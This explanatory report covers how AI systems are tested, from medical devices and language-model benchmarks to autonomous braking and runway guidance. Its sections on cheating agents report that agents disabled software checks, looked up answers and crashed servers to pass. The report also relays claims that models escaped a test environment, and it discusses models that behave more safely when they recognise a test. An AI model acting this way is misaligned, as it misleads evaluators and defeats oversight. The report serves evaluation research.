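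To find out why testing at several sites matters, Wu and colleagues also trained models on X-rays from one hospital to detect collapsed lungs, and found that they performed substantially worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The count of 93 devices is less certain evidence of poor testing, because a maker may have tested at several hospitals without saying so in the public summary, though a hospital reading that summary could not have known.

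A larger review suggests that public evidence remained limited. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 devices and found reports of clinical performance studies for 505 (56%). Of those studies, 41 were prospective and another 12 were randomised. Only 29% gave results by sex and 23% addressed age groups, although the 2021 principles mention both.

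The earlier review found that 4 of 130 devices (3%) had been tested prospectively, and the later, larger one found 53 of 903 (6%). This difference could be an artefact, because the reviews used different definitions and the later one includes many of the devices in the earlier one. A better comparison would sort devices by year of authorisation and apply the same definitions to all of them. For now, there is no good evidence of a large improvement, though there could easily be a small one that these figures don't show.

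Large multi-site studies exist, particularly in breast cancer screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 sites in Germany. With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back a similar share of women. The radiologists could choose when to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed.

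A Swedish trial avoided that problem by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screening rounds in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that screening with AI was not much worse. It applies most directly to Swedish screening centres. A hospital with different patients and less experienced radiologists would still want to test the AI locally.

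None of these studies can show that guidance changed how companies test. Wu and colleagues published their review in April 2021 and the sepsis study followed in June, both before the regulators' principles in October. If companies began testing at more hospitals after that, the cause could have been bad publicity or harder questions from hospitals. The kinds of device on the market have also changed. A researcher would need a comparable group of companies that the guidance didn't reach, which is hard to find when the same companies sell in many countries.

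The effect of change control plans should be easier to study, because FDA names an authorised plan in the device's authorisation letter. Researchers could compare devices with and without plans on how often their makers update them and how the updates perform at different hospitals. The comparison would need care, because companies that volunteer for a plan may already be better at testing than those that don't.

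## How are language models and agents tested when their uses cannot be listed in advance?

The developer of a program that reads chest X-rays knows what the program will receive, but a language model replies to almost any request, and its developer doesn't know whether the next one will concern a rash, a tax form or a broken printer. Nobody can list every subject, language and phrasing, so nobody can write an operational design domain (ODD) for the model or check that the test data cover it. Agents are even harder to test, because each action they take changes the situation they face next. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible paths through a single task.

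### Limiting the claim instead of the conditions

When a model's uses cannot be listed in advance, evaluators limit what they claim. In November 2024, ten governments, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, set up a network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells outside evaluators to decide why they are testing a model and then define a "measurement construct", the specific ability they want to measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions. Evaluators should also state what the construct leaves out.

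Suppose a benefits office wants a language model to answer claimants' questions. A usable construct might be "states the correct amount of housing benefit for a single adult when the question contains all the necessary facts", because "good at benefits" is too vague to measure. This construct excludes couples and people who forget to mention their savings, so a score of 90% would not measure how well the model answers them.

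A construct gives weaker protection than an ODD. If the ODD for the cab camera excludes snow, the operator has to switch the camera off when it snows. But a construct restricts only what the evaluator may claim, so it doesn't stop a couple from asking the model about their benefits. The office could recover some of that protection by specifying which topics, languages and users the assistant will serve, and having ordinary software pass everything else to staff. The methods for checking data against an ODD would then become useful again, although claimants' questions vary in more ways than railway signals do.

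When a model's uses cannot be listed in advance, there is good reason to test the finished application as well as the model. In its ARIA programme, NIST (2025) evaluates applications built on generative AI through the same kind of software connection that a customer would use. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the parent of the AI Verify Foundation, has written a *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (an LLM is a large language model). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science refers evaluators to this kit for choosing a measure that suits an application's purpose, such as hiring.

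An employer might worry most about overlooking strong candidates, or about interviewing weak ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are strong. A lenient screening program selects 300 people, including 95 of the strong ones. Its recall (the share of strong candidates it finds) is 95%, but its precision (the share of its selections who are strong) is only 32%. A strict program selects 60 people, 54 of them strong, so its recall is 54% and its precision is 90%. Both could use the same language model with different instructions, so the employer couldn't choose between them by testing the model alone.

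### NIST's draft on automated benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In January 2026, CAISI published NIST AI 800-2, a draft on using benchmarks that software can score, and announced it in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or independently test AI. Its practices are voluntary and come partly from tests of advanced models that CAISI ran with leading US developers. CAISI accepted comments until 31 March 2026. The international network's guidance from July still links to the initial draft, so NIST had probably not issued a final version by then.

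The draft has three parts: defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The network's guidance builds on the draft and adds detail on several steps.

Evaluators start by recording what they want to measure and how somebody will use the result. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI also wants them to document what each benchmark measures, and whether it measures their goal directly or is only a proxy. For example, the benefits office might find a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions about tax law. A model that does well on it can probably read rules, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the model can answer claimants' questions without a list of options.

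The benchmark also has to be difficult enough to distinguish between models. If two models score 98% and 99% on 200 questions, they differ by two questions, and the office has learned almost nothing about which is better. The network calls such a benchmark "saturated". It also warns that automating the scoring can push evaluators towards testing what software can score easily. A program can check whether the assistant gave the right amount in pounds far more easily than it can check whether a worried claimant understood the explanation.

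The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation, applied NIST's draft guidance to models that recommend homes to buyers, looking for racial bias. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) concludes that evaluators make the decisions with the highest stakes when they choose what to measure. A careful test of whether the recommended homes match the buyer's budget would miss a model that steers Black buyers towards particular neighbourhoods. NFHA wants NIST to recommend explicit tests for discrimination, in which evaluators change only a protected characteristic such as race and compare the outputs.

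A test for different treatment by race needs a baseline, because language models often answer the same request differently each time. If the recommended neighbourhood changes in 15% of pairs of identical requests and in 22% of pairs that differ only in the buyer's race, the extra seven percentage points are the evidence of different treatment.

The evaluators then fix a protocol, which covers the wording of the prompts, the model's settings and the scoring method. They should score every model's answers the same way, but whether to give every model the same prompt depends on the objective. To find out the most a model can do, they may need to adjust the prompt until the model's answers address the intended task. The network calls this capability elicitation. An evaluator who skips it may report that a model can't do something it could have done with a clearer prompt.

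Elicitation can also inflate a score. Suppose the benefits office tries 20 prompts on the same 96 questions, and the model's true accuracy with each prompt is 80%. Each score has a standard error of about four points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be more than seven points above the true accuracy. The network therefore asks evaluators to keep three separate sets of questions: two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning the prompts, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

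With 400 questions, the office might use 4 for exploring, 300 for tuning and 96 for the final score. A final score of 80% would then have a margin of error of about eight points either way. If the office kept 300 questions for the final score, the margin would be about 4.5 points. The network acknowledges that its percentages are a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with few questions and little tuning to do would have good reason to change them.

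Another language model often scores the answers, and its errors can give equally accurate systems different scores. Suppose two assistants each get 80% of answers right, and the judging model wrongly rejects 10% of the right answers from both. It accepts 5% of the wrong answers from the plainer assistant but 40% from the other, which writes more persuasively. The plainer assistant then scores 73% and the persuasive one 80%. The network asks evaluators to compare the judge's scores with human ones on a representative sample, which could reveal this problem.

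NFHA found such checks essential. When its staff audited the raw data from the housing test by hand, they found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. NFHA's letter does not include a count of these failures, so it is better evidence that they occur than of how often. NFHA also encountered the risk that the company providing the judging model can withdraw it, which breaks the evaluation and makes later scores hard to compare with earlier ones.

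**Analysis and reporting.** CAISI recommends giving a margin of error with each score and avoiding claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. It also encourages evaluators to consider publishing results for individual questions, and describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. Researchers at Princeton University strongly support this practice in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). When they checked transcripts of customer service agents against a list of rules, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which final scores alone would not have shown.

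According to Smith's summary, CAISI also says benchmarks work best when the tasks are structured, the answers are verifiable and both stay stable over time. They work less well for tasks that are subjective, change over time or involve people. The benefits office has questions of all three kinds. Whether a reply is kind is subjective. The right amount of benefit changes whenever the government changes the rates, so correct answers would no longer match last year's answer key. And a benchmark can't show whether staff notice the assistant's mistakes. CAISI expects to publish guidelines for other types of evaluation.

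### Accuracy on these questions and on similar ones

Evaluators who follow the 800-2 draft still have to decide what a margin of error refers to. In February 2026, about three weeks after that draft, CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory published NIST AI 800-3. NIST's summary of it, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions.

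Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that a model answers question *i* correctly. Suppose the benchmark has *n* questions and the evaluators ask each one *k* times. If the answers are independent, the standard error (SE) of the average score is

for benchmark accuracy: SE² = average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / *nk*

for generalised accuracy: SE² = variance of *p*ᵢ between questions / *n* + average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / *nk*

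Both formulas include a term for the model's inconsistency on a single question, which repeated runs reduce. The formula for generalised accuracy also includes a term for the choice of questions, which an evaluator can reduce only by adding more questions.

Suppose a steady model always answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and never answers the other 50 correctly. Its score is exactly 50% in every run, so its benchmark accuracy has no sampling error at all. But the variance of *p*ᵢ is 0.25, and the standard error for the wider population is

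√(0.25 / 100) = 0.05

or five points. A different 100 questions from the same population could easily have produced 45% or 55%. Now suppose an erratic model has an even chance on every question:

| Model | Runs per question | SE on these 100 questions | SE on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 0 points | 5 points |
| Steady | 10 | 0 points | 5 points |
| Erratic | 1 | 5 points | 5 points |
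| Erratic | 10 | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |

After a single run, either model could have about 50 right answers, so the evaluators couldn't tell them apart. After ten runs, the steady model has answered each question correctly either every time or never, while the erratic one has answered most questions correctly between three and seven times. Repeated runs therefore show evaluators which kind of model they have, even when they can't reduce the margin.

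The distinction can change the result of a comparison. Suppose a newer version of the steady model always answers 54 of the 100 questions correctly, getting ten right that the old version missed and missing six that the old version got right. On these questions the new version is better by four points, with no uncertainty. But as an estimate for similar questions, that difference has a standard error of about four points, so the lead could easily be luck in the choice of questions. NIST found pairs of real models that differed significantly on the benchmark itself but not on the wider population of questions.

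NIST recommends that evaluators state which accuracy they mean, and demonstrates one way to estimate the generalised kind, with a generalised linear mixed model. A simple version is

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *a* − *d*

where *a* is the ability of the language model and *d* is the difficulty of the question. A language model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. The evaluators usually assume that the difficulties follow a bell curve, and estimate its width from the answers. The width shows how much questions differ, and the remaining variation is the inconsistency on each question.

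NIST fitted such statistical models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The language models averaged about 83% on two groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. One group asked about simple tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments were valid. The average doesn't show that the language models answered individual table questions more consistently than logic questions, but did much better on some table questions than on others. An evaluator who wants a more precise result should therefore write more table questions, while repeated runs would help more with the logic questions.

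The method can also expose bad questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the difficulty for language models was only weakly related to the difficulty that the question writers had assigned. Different questions may be difficult for people and for models, or the writers may have misjudged the difficulty.

NIST found that the mixed model often gives a narrower margin than simple averaging when its assumptions hold, but they don't always hold. For example, the steady model above would fit a bell curve badly, because every question is either trivial or impossible for it. Evaluators can check for some of these problems, but a team without a statistician may do better with plain averages and repeated runs.

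Neither kind of accuracy covers a different population of users or tasks. "Similar questions" means questions that could have come from the same source. If officials wrote all 100 questions for the benefits office in formal English, a generalised accuracy of 90% describes other questions that officials might write in formal English. If the model gets 60% of hurried, misspelt questions right and these make up 70% of what claimants send, its accuracy in use is 69%. This is the same covariate shift as at the level crossing, but it is harder to correct because nobody has a complete list of the ways people's questions differ, whereas the railway can record the time of day for each image.

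### Measuring what people can do with a model

Accuracy also doesn't measure what a person does with the answer. A model might score well on chemistry questions without helping a beginner in a laboratory who doesn't know what to ask. It might also save an expert hours of searching despite a low score. An uplift study directly measures how much a model helps, by comparing how well people do a task with the model and with their usual resources, such as an internet search.

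On 24 November 2026, NIST published the initial public draft of a guide to these studies, SP 2400-801. It announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" is the administration's term for AI. Comments are open until 22 February 2027, so the guide may still change a lot.

Suppose researchers give 200 beginners a task that malicious people could use to cause harm, or a harmless substitute for it. They randomly assign 100 to use only the internet and 100 to use a language model as well. In the internet-only group, 20 people succeed, compared with 32 in the group with the model. The uplift is 12 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error is also about 12 points either way, so a study of this size would barely distinguish a large effect from none. Researchers could test a model on thousands of benchmark questions in the time it takes to recruit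 the participants, and the developer may release a newer model before the study ends.

The result also applies only to people like the participants. Beginners may gain more than experts because they have more to learn, or less because they can't recognise a wrong answer. A study of students would be, at best, indirect evidence of whether a model would help a trained chemist make a weapon.

### Questions the model has already seen

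Developers train language models on huge collections of text from the internet, which can include benchmark questions and their answers. Suppose a model has memorised 20% of a benchmark and can solve 60% of the other questions. Its score is

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%

which is eight points too high. Evaluators call this contamination. It violates the assumption behind every margin of error in the previous sections, because the test questions are no longer new to the model.

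The obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret. NIST withholds the test data in its AI Technology Evaluation programme. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported the programme's launch in July, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* says NIST intends it to be more rigorous and objective than the usual public benchmarks. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, also keeps many of the prompts secret in AILuminate, its benchmark for chatbot safety. AILuminate measures how often a chatbot gives an unsafe answer in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime. This list of hazards is a little like an ODD and has the same weakness, since it can't cover a hazard nobody thought to include.

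Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the test. The answer key for τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents, contained wrong answers, so an agent that confidently solved one of those tasks was marked wrong and looked overconfident. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, the Princeton researchers report that when they used only tasks without known grading errors, almost all the agents looked better at predicting their own failures. Organisers who keep their answer key private have to find such errors themselves or let trusted outsiders inspect it. They could also publish old questions after replacing them, though this means writing new ones regularly.

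Secret questions protect only against memorisation. If officials wrote the secret questions in formal English too, the benefits office would get a score less inflated by memorisation, but the score still wouldn't show how well the system handles questions written the way the office's users write them.

### New wording, languages and tools

The same Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents in more than 500 benchmark runs. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions without changing the meaning, rearranged the data and simulated faults in the software around the agent. The agents often coped well when a service failed to respond, but rewording the request could make them fail or take different actions.

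One accuracy figure can hide this inconsistency. If an agent succeeds at a task 70% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is

1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 99.8%

and the chance of five successes is

0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

A programmer who can check each attempt and keep the best might care about the 99.8%, but the benefits office should care much more about the 17%, because it has to send every claimant a correct letter the first time. Some developers report pass@*k*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, so a reader has to know *k* before comparing two scores.

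The researchers also looked at models released between early 2024 and late 2025. Accuracy rose steadily, but a combined measure of consistency, robustness and the ability to predict failures improved only slightly. They used few benchmarks and describe their findings as preliminary. Agents have become much more capable since late 2025, so the gap may have changed. But the study is good reason not to assume that a more accurate agent is more dependable, and to repeat the reworded tests whenever the developer releases a new version.

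Members of the international network have run a joint exercise in which several institutes tested the same models in ten languages and human reviewers checked the automated judge. The strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of the judge both varied with the language and the kind of harm. An office that serves Malay speakers therefore needs test questions in Malay and someone who reads Malay to check at least a sample of the scores. In a later joint exercise on agents, the institutes focused on problems with the test methods, because the methods were too new for a ranking of the models to mean much.

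An evaluator can also test a different system from the one people use. Companies that run the same model for customers may compress it to save money, or limit how much text it can read at once. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends recording the provider and comparing early results with the developer's published scores, because an average score may hide a fault in the set-up. An agent's tools matter at least as much. If the benefits office tested its agent with a database that returned dates as "3 May" and then switched to one that returns "05/03", the agent could calculate the wrong deadline even though the model had not changed.

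### Agents that cheat

Agents can use their tools to get a good score without doing the task. In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI defined cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it. They used an AI tool to search CAISI's old transcripts for examples and found two main kinds. In solution contamination, an agent finds the answer, for instance by searching the internet for a walkthrough of a security puzzle. In grader gaming, an agent satisfies the scoring program without solving the problem. Some agents asked to repair software disabled the checks that would have shown it was still broken.

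The table shows the share of all transcripts in which cheating led to a successful result. The figures are lower bounds because the search may have missed cases.

| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Looked up answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
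| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks | 0.2% |
| CAISI's internal CVE-Bench (attacks on known software flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

Most of these rates are too low to affect a comparison, but a rate of 4.8% can matter a great deal. If an agent appeared to succeed in 20% of its attempts at CVE-Bench, almost a quarter of those successes would be false. The rates could also rise as agents get better at solving problems, because finding a loophole is a kind of problem-solving.

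Hamin and Edelman suggest reading transcripts, closing loopholes and telling the agent the rules. Cutting off the internet prevents some cheating, but it can make the test less like the agent's real work, since a coding agent could normally look things up. Evaluators have to decide whether to measure what the agent knows or what it can do with ordinary tools, and state which they chose.

Testing an agent can itself be dangerous. PYMNTS links the launch of NIST's platform to reports that OpenAI's models had escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is planning voluntary principles for handling agents that go beyond their assigned task during training or evaluation. It also plans another task group in its consortium, on what agents can do and how to monitor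 and contain them.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if something in its input suggests that it is in a test. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to 1% of dangerous requests when it recognises a test and to 10% when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of the test requests, the evaluators will measure

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

while the rate in ordinary use is 10%. A random sample of conditions doesn't solve this problem, because the cue comes from the test itself.

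Evaluators can look for transcripts in which the model mentions that it might be in a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks them to report these cases and discuss how they may have affected the results, but warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Suppose the model in the example mentions the test in 30% of transcripts and recognises it silently in another 50%. If the evaluators discard the transcripts that mention it, the unsafe rate in the rest is

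(0.5 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%) / 0.7 ≈ 3.6%

which is still far below 10%. To correct the estimate properly, they would need to know how often the model silently recognised the test, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to measure that.

The evaluators could make the test harder to recognise by copying requests from real users, with names and other private details removed. This should work fairly well for the benefits assistant, because the office receives real questions every day. A realistic test is much harder to build for an agent that might attack a computer network. The evaluators can't let it attack a real hospital, so they have to build an imitation, which a capable agent may recognise as a test because it has no patients.

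## What happened when the guidance was applied to real systems?

A few teams have applied published guidance to a working system and reported the results in detail. The fullest public record is for SMIRK, a program that brakes a car automatically when it is about to hit a pedestrian. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) used AMLAS to build a safety case for SMIRK's learned component, and they published the case, the code and 185 gigabytes of data. They come from a Swedish research institute, Lund University and four engineering companies. They believe they were the first group outside the AMLAS team to apply it comprehensively, although that team gave them a workshop.

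SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. Its radar finds an object ahead and calculates how soon the car will hit it. If the collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. An autoencoder then checks whether the object resembles the training data, and ordinary rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the combined evidence is strong enough, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

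The team chose a very narrow ODD. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a steady speed. Even with these limits, AMLAS required 34 pieces of evidence, and the project took two years.

### Requirements that AMLAS left to the team

SMIRK had to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy, miss no more than 7% of those within 50 metres, and make at most one false detection per 1,000 images. The team took the 93% figure from a worked example in AMLAS and confirmed by testing that SMIRK could reach it, but this doesn't show that 93% is safe enough.

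The team also had to decide how often each kind of pedestrian should appear in the data. In Sweden, people under 20 make up 23% of the population, 27% of the pedestrians in accidents and 12% of those in fatal accidents. A dataset could be representative of any of these three groups. The team roughly matched the proportions in fatal accidents, then raised the share of adult women from 31% to 37.5% to reduce possible gender bias. This seems sensible, but another team could follow the same guidance and choose differently.

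People from all the partner organisations formally inspected the requirements and added two that were missing: SMIRK must recognise pedestrians of any size, and of any appearance. This is some of the best evidence from the trial that the procedure is useful, because the team might otherwise have trained and tested the network without them.

### How SMIRK handled unfamiliar objects

The simulator offered eight human figures and five simple shapes. The developers trained the network on three of the figures and on cylinders. Engineers from a different company then ran the final test with a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which the network had seen. These were the results for the 158,066 test images within 80 metres:

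| | Network alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 (0.21%) | 23 (0.015%) |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

The network alone made too many false detections to meet the requirement. The autoencoder solved this by rejecting every cube and pyramid, but SMIRK then missed 14 times as many pedestrians. The team had reason to accept some extra misses, because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK overlooks but can do nothing if the car suddenly brakes for a traffic cone.

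However, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were images of the construction worker, perhaps because his work clothes looked unlike anything the training figures wore. All the additional misses were within 50 metres. Each figure appears in roughly 31,000 images at that range, so SMIRK must have missed the worker in about 8% of them. That is above the 7% limit, but the limit applied to all pedestrians together, and the combined rate was 3.2%. Borg and colleagues checked children separately and found them within the limit. The requirement to recognise people whatever their appearance could have protected the worker too, but it set no numerical limit.

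A single false alarm from the autoencoder can matter a lot, because once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it for the rest of the encounter. The autoencoder was also unreliable at close range, where the team had few training images, so they switched it off for objects nearer than 10 metres.

They also had to choose which part of the image to give it. With the whole image, it could detect nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone on the road changed too little of the picture to stand out. With only the area around the detected object, it could reject shapes. A car would probably need both checks.

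"False detection" is a slightly misleading term here. The team compared the box that the network drew with the correct one, and counted a detection as false if the area they shared was less than half their combined area. Suppose the correct box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the network's box covers only the top 40 pixels of it. The overlap is

(40 × 40) / (40 × 100) = 0.4

so this counts as a false detection, even though a pedestrian is there and the car should brake. The autoencoder had rejected every cube and pyramid, so the 23 remaining false detections were probably all of this kind. In 21 of them, the pedestrian was within 50 metres.

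### Driving tests

The team then tested the whole system. Six variables, including the pedestrian's speed and starting point, gave 2,430 combinations, which the team reduced to 25 scenarios that covered every pair of values. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. In the other, the car slowed from 11 metres per second to about 3 before impact.

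The listed pass criterion was that SMIRK should start braking, so both tests that ended in a collision still passed. This criterion is defensible for testing the learned component, since a better network could not have made SMIRK brake sooner. But a reader who saw only "25 out of 25" might assume nobody was hit. SMIRK also ignored the simple shapes in 13 other scenarios, and it passed again when the team varied the numerical settings by up to 10%.

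### What the simulator left out

The simulated scenes barely varied apart from moving clouds, and nothing appeared in them unless somebody had scripted it. The network therefore never had to distinguish a pedestrian from a deer, a postbox or the shadow of a tree. The team found that the network could not even distinguish people from simple shapes until they added images of cylinders to the training data. They did not resolve how to specify which objects other than pedestrians a simulated dataset should contain.

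The radar was simplified too, so that all pedestrians produced one signal and all shapes produced another. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signals might have changed the results. The catalogue of figures also had no girls or female road workers, so the team couldn't test SMIRK on either.

The SMIRK team warns that nobody should ever use the system in a real vehicle, but expects its requirements to carry over to one fairly well, with the biggest changes in managing the data and deploying the model. The partner companies were so worried about liability that the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what. A manufacturer could hardly do that, because someone reviewing a real safety case may need to know who did the work and whether the testers were independent.

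### Landing guidance over Florida

Daedalean and the FAA tested a learned system in flight. For a year from September 2020, they applied the W-shaped process from Daedalean's earlier studies with EASA to a system that guides small aircraft towards a runway. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the project from Daedalean's side.

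One neural network finds the runway in the camera image. Another extracts six measurements, such as the angle between the runway's edges, and ordinary software converts these into the aircraft's position. The system is limited to operating 0.3 to 2 nautical miles from a marked, hard-surfaced runway, with the sun more than five degrees above the horizon and at least four kilometres of visibility.

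On 31 March 2021, a pilot flew 18 approaches in a Cessna carrying the prototype, while FAA staff watched. On the first approach, to a runway from the training data, guidance began about 1.9 nautical miles out and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track for most of the way. At two kilometres, 0.3 degrees is about 10 metres, which is also the uncertainty the team assumed for GPS, so the flights could reveal large errors but not measure small ones.

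The most interesting approaches were the seven to runways that were not in the networks' training data. The system performed well in five. In the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and made the system's estimates very uncertain, but the system detected this and gave no guidance. This is encouraging evidence of generalisation, but it would be stronger if the seven approaches had been at different airports. Both of the new runways were at Vero Beach, in the same part of Florida as some of the training runways.

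Other problems had several causes:

- **Sharp turns:** The system lost the runway for a few seconds because the prototype's computer could search for it only every 1.4 seconds.
- **A river:** Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river whose two bridges looked like the ends of a runway.
- **Poor light:** As the light faded, the system began its guidance later. On the final landing, after sunset, it didn't find the runway at all. FAA pilots reported that they could still see the runway in the evening conditions.
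- **A wrong width:** The database gave a slightly incorrect width for one runway, so the system underestimated its distance and altitude.

The system was outside its operating limits on the final landing, so giving no guidance was acceptable. But it gave none because it failed to find a runway, not because it detected that it was too dark. It had still given guidance on an earlier approach, when the runway was barely visible. A pilot might find that guidance useful, but it also means that nothing in the prototype enforced the daylight limit.

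Out-of-distribution detection might have flagged the river, but the team had switched the detector off because it wasn't finished, so the flights don't show how well it works. The team instead evaluated it on recorded images, including false runway detections from earlier flights. At the threshold they chose, precision and recall were both above 96%.

An ordinary mistake like the width error can affect a learned system. In a single camera image, a runway 20 metres wide at one kilometre looks as wide as one 40 metres wide at two kilometres, so the software needs the true width to work out the distance. If the database figure is 5% too small, the estimated distance will also be about 5% too short, even if the neural network makes no error. Learning assurance wouldn't prevent this, so somebody also has to check the database.

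AVweb (2022) reported that the FAA released the findings on 23 May 2022, and described the system as having "robust performance" on both trained and untrained runways. That description is fair for most of the approaches in good light, but it omits the two approaches on which the system gave no guidance.

### The missing data behind the guarantee

The team also tried to show that their data covered the operating conditions. They divided three position parameters into ten ranges each, which gives 1,000 combinations, and found data for about 700. Many of the missing combinations were positions that are dangerous to fly in, such as very close to the runway and at a large angle to it. They also needed more images taken in bad weather, over deserts and of runways wider than 50 metres. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that their data were not complete enough, as they had expected for a project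 of this size.

They then demonstrated how to calculate a generalisation guarantee. If a network's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, its average error on new images should differ from the average on *n* independent test images by no more than

√2 × σ × erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √*n*

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails and erf⁻¹ is a standard function related to the bell curve. They measured errors in units of the network's own stated uncertainty, assumed that σ was at most 5 and set δ below one in 100 million. With a million images, the margin is about 0.029. With 10,000 images it would be ten times as large.

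They didn't have a million test images, so they assumed, "optimistically" in their words, that a million would give the same results as their validation data. Collecting that many would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, at six images per second, and 20 annotators would need about six weeks to label them. Neighbouring images from one flight also aren't independent, so the true margin would be wider.

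The team also left one runway out of the calculation because the network's errors there were clearly biased, probably for lack of training data. They disclosed this, and it is reasonable when demonstrating a formula, but it would be a serious flaw in an application for approval. The guarantee would exclude a runway where the system was known to do badly, and a pilot approaching a new runway has no way of knowing whether the system will do badly there too.

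The value of these results depends on how the system is used. The team classified incorrect guidance without a warning as a major failure when a pilot can look out of the window. They classified it as catastrophic when the aircraft lands itself, and called for an independent monitor in that case. The same 18 approaches could usefully support a case for the first use, but would add very little to a case for the second.

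The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) deals with DAL A, the strictest level of development assurance in aviation, which applies to functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Its method is Overarching Properties, in which applicants argue that a system has a few general properties instead of following a detailed list of steps. No public trial of the ED-324 draft or the AIST guideline seems to have produced results as detailed as those for SMIRK or the Florida flights yet.

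### Assessing somebody else's system

The SMIRK and Daedalean teams applied the guidance to systems they had built themselves. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot instead paired organisations that use generative AI with specialist testers. An outside tester first has to learn what the application is for, get access to it and agree with its owner on which failures matter.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have tried a process for such outsiders. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) bases the roles and stages of this process partly on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. An assessor interviews the people responsible for a system, collects its data, code and documents, and grades both how they built it and how well it turned out. The grades run from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and the description of the next grade up serves as a recommendation.

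The researchers applied the process to two systems in organisations with more than 1,000 employees each. One was a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, for which they interviewed four people. The other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, for which they interviewed seven. They report that the process was usable in both settings and that it revealed problems specific to each system.

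This is useful early evidence, but it has several weaknesses. The firm had already retired its tool and the agency was still testing its own, so the researchers couldn't compare their grades with how either system was performing in use. They also revised the questions after the first case, and the same team designed the process, applied it and judged the results. Six outside experts also gave their opinions, but only after a ten-minute presentation, so they could probably spot a major gap in the process but not judge how hard it would be to carry out.

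None of the 11 interviewees took part as somebody who needed housing, although the process includes the communities a system affects among the groups an assessor should hear from. All 11 led, designed, developed, deployed or used the systems. An applicant might have known about problems that the staff hadn't noticed, such as a form that people without a fixed address can't complete.

### Would these systems fail less often?

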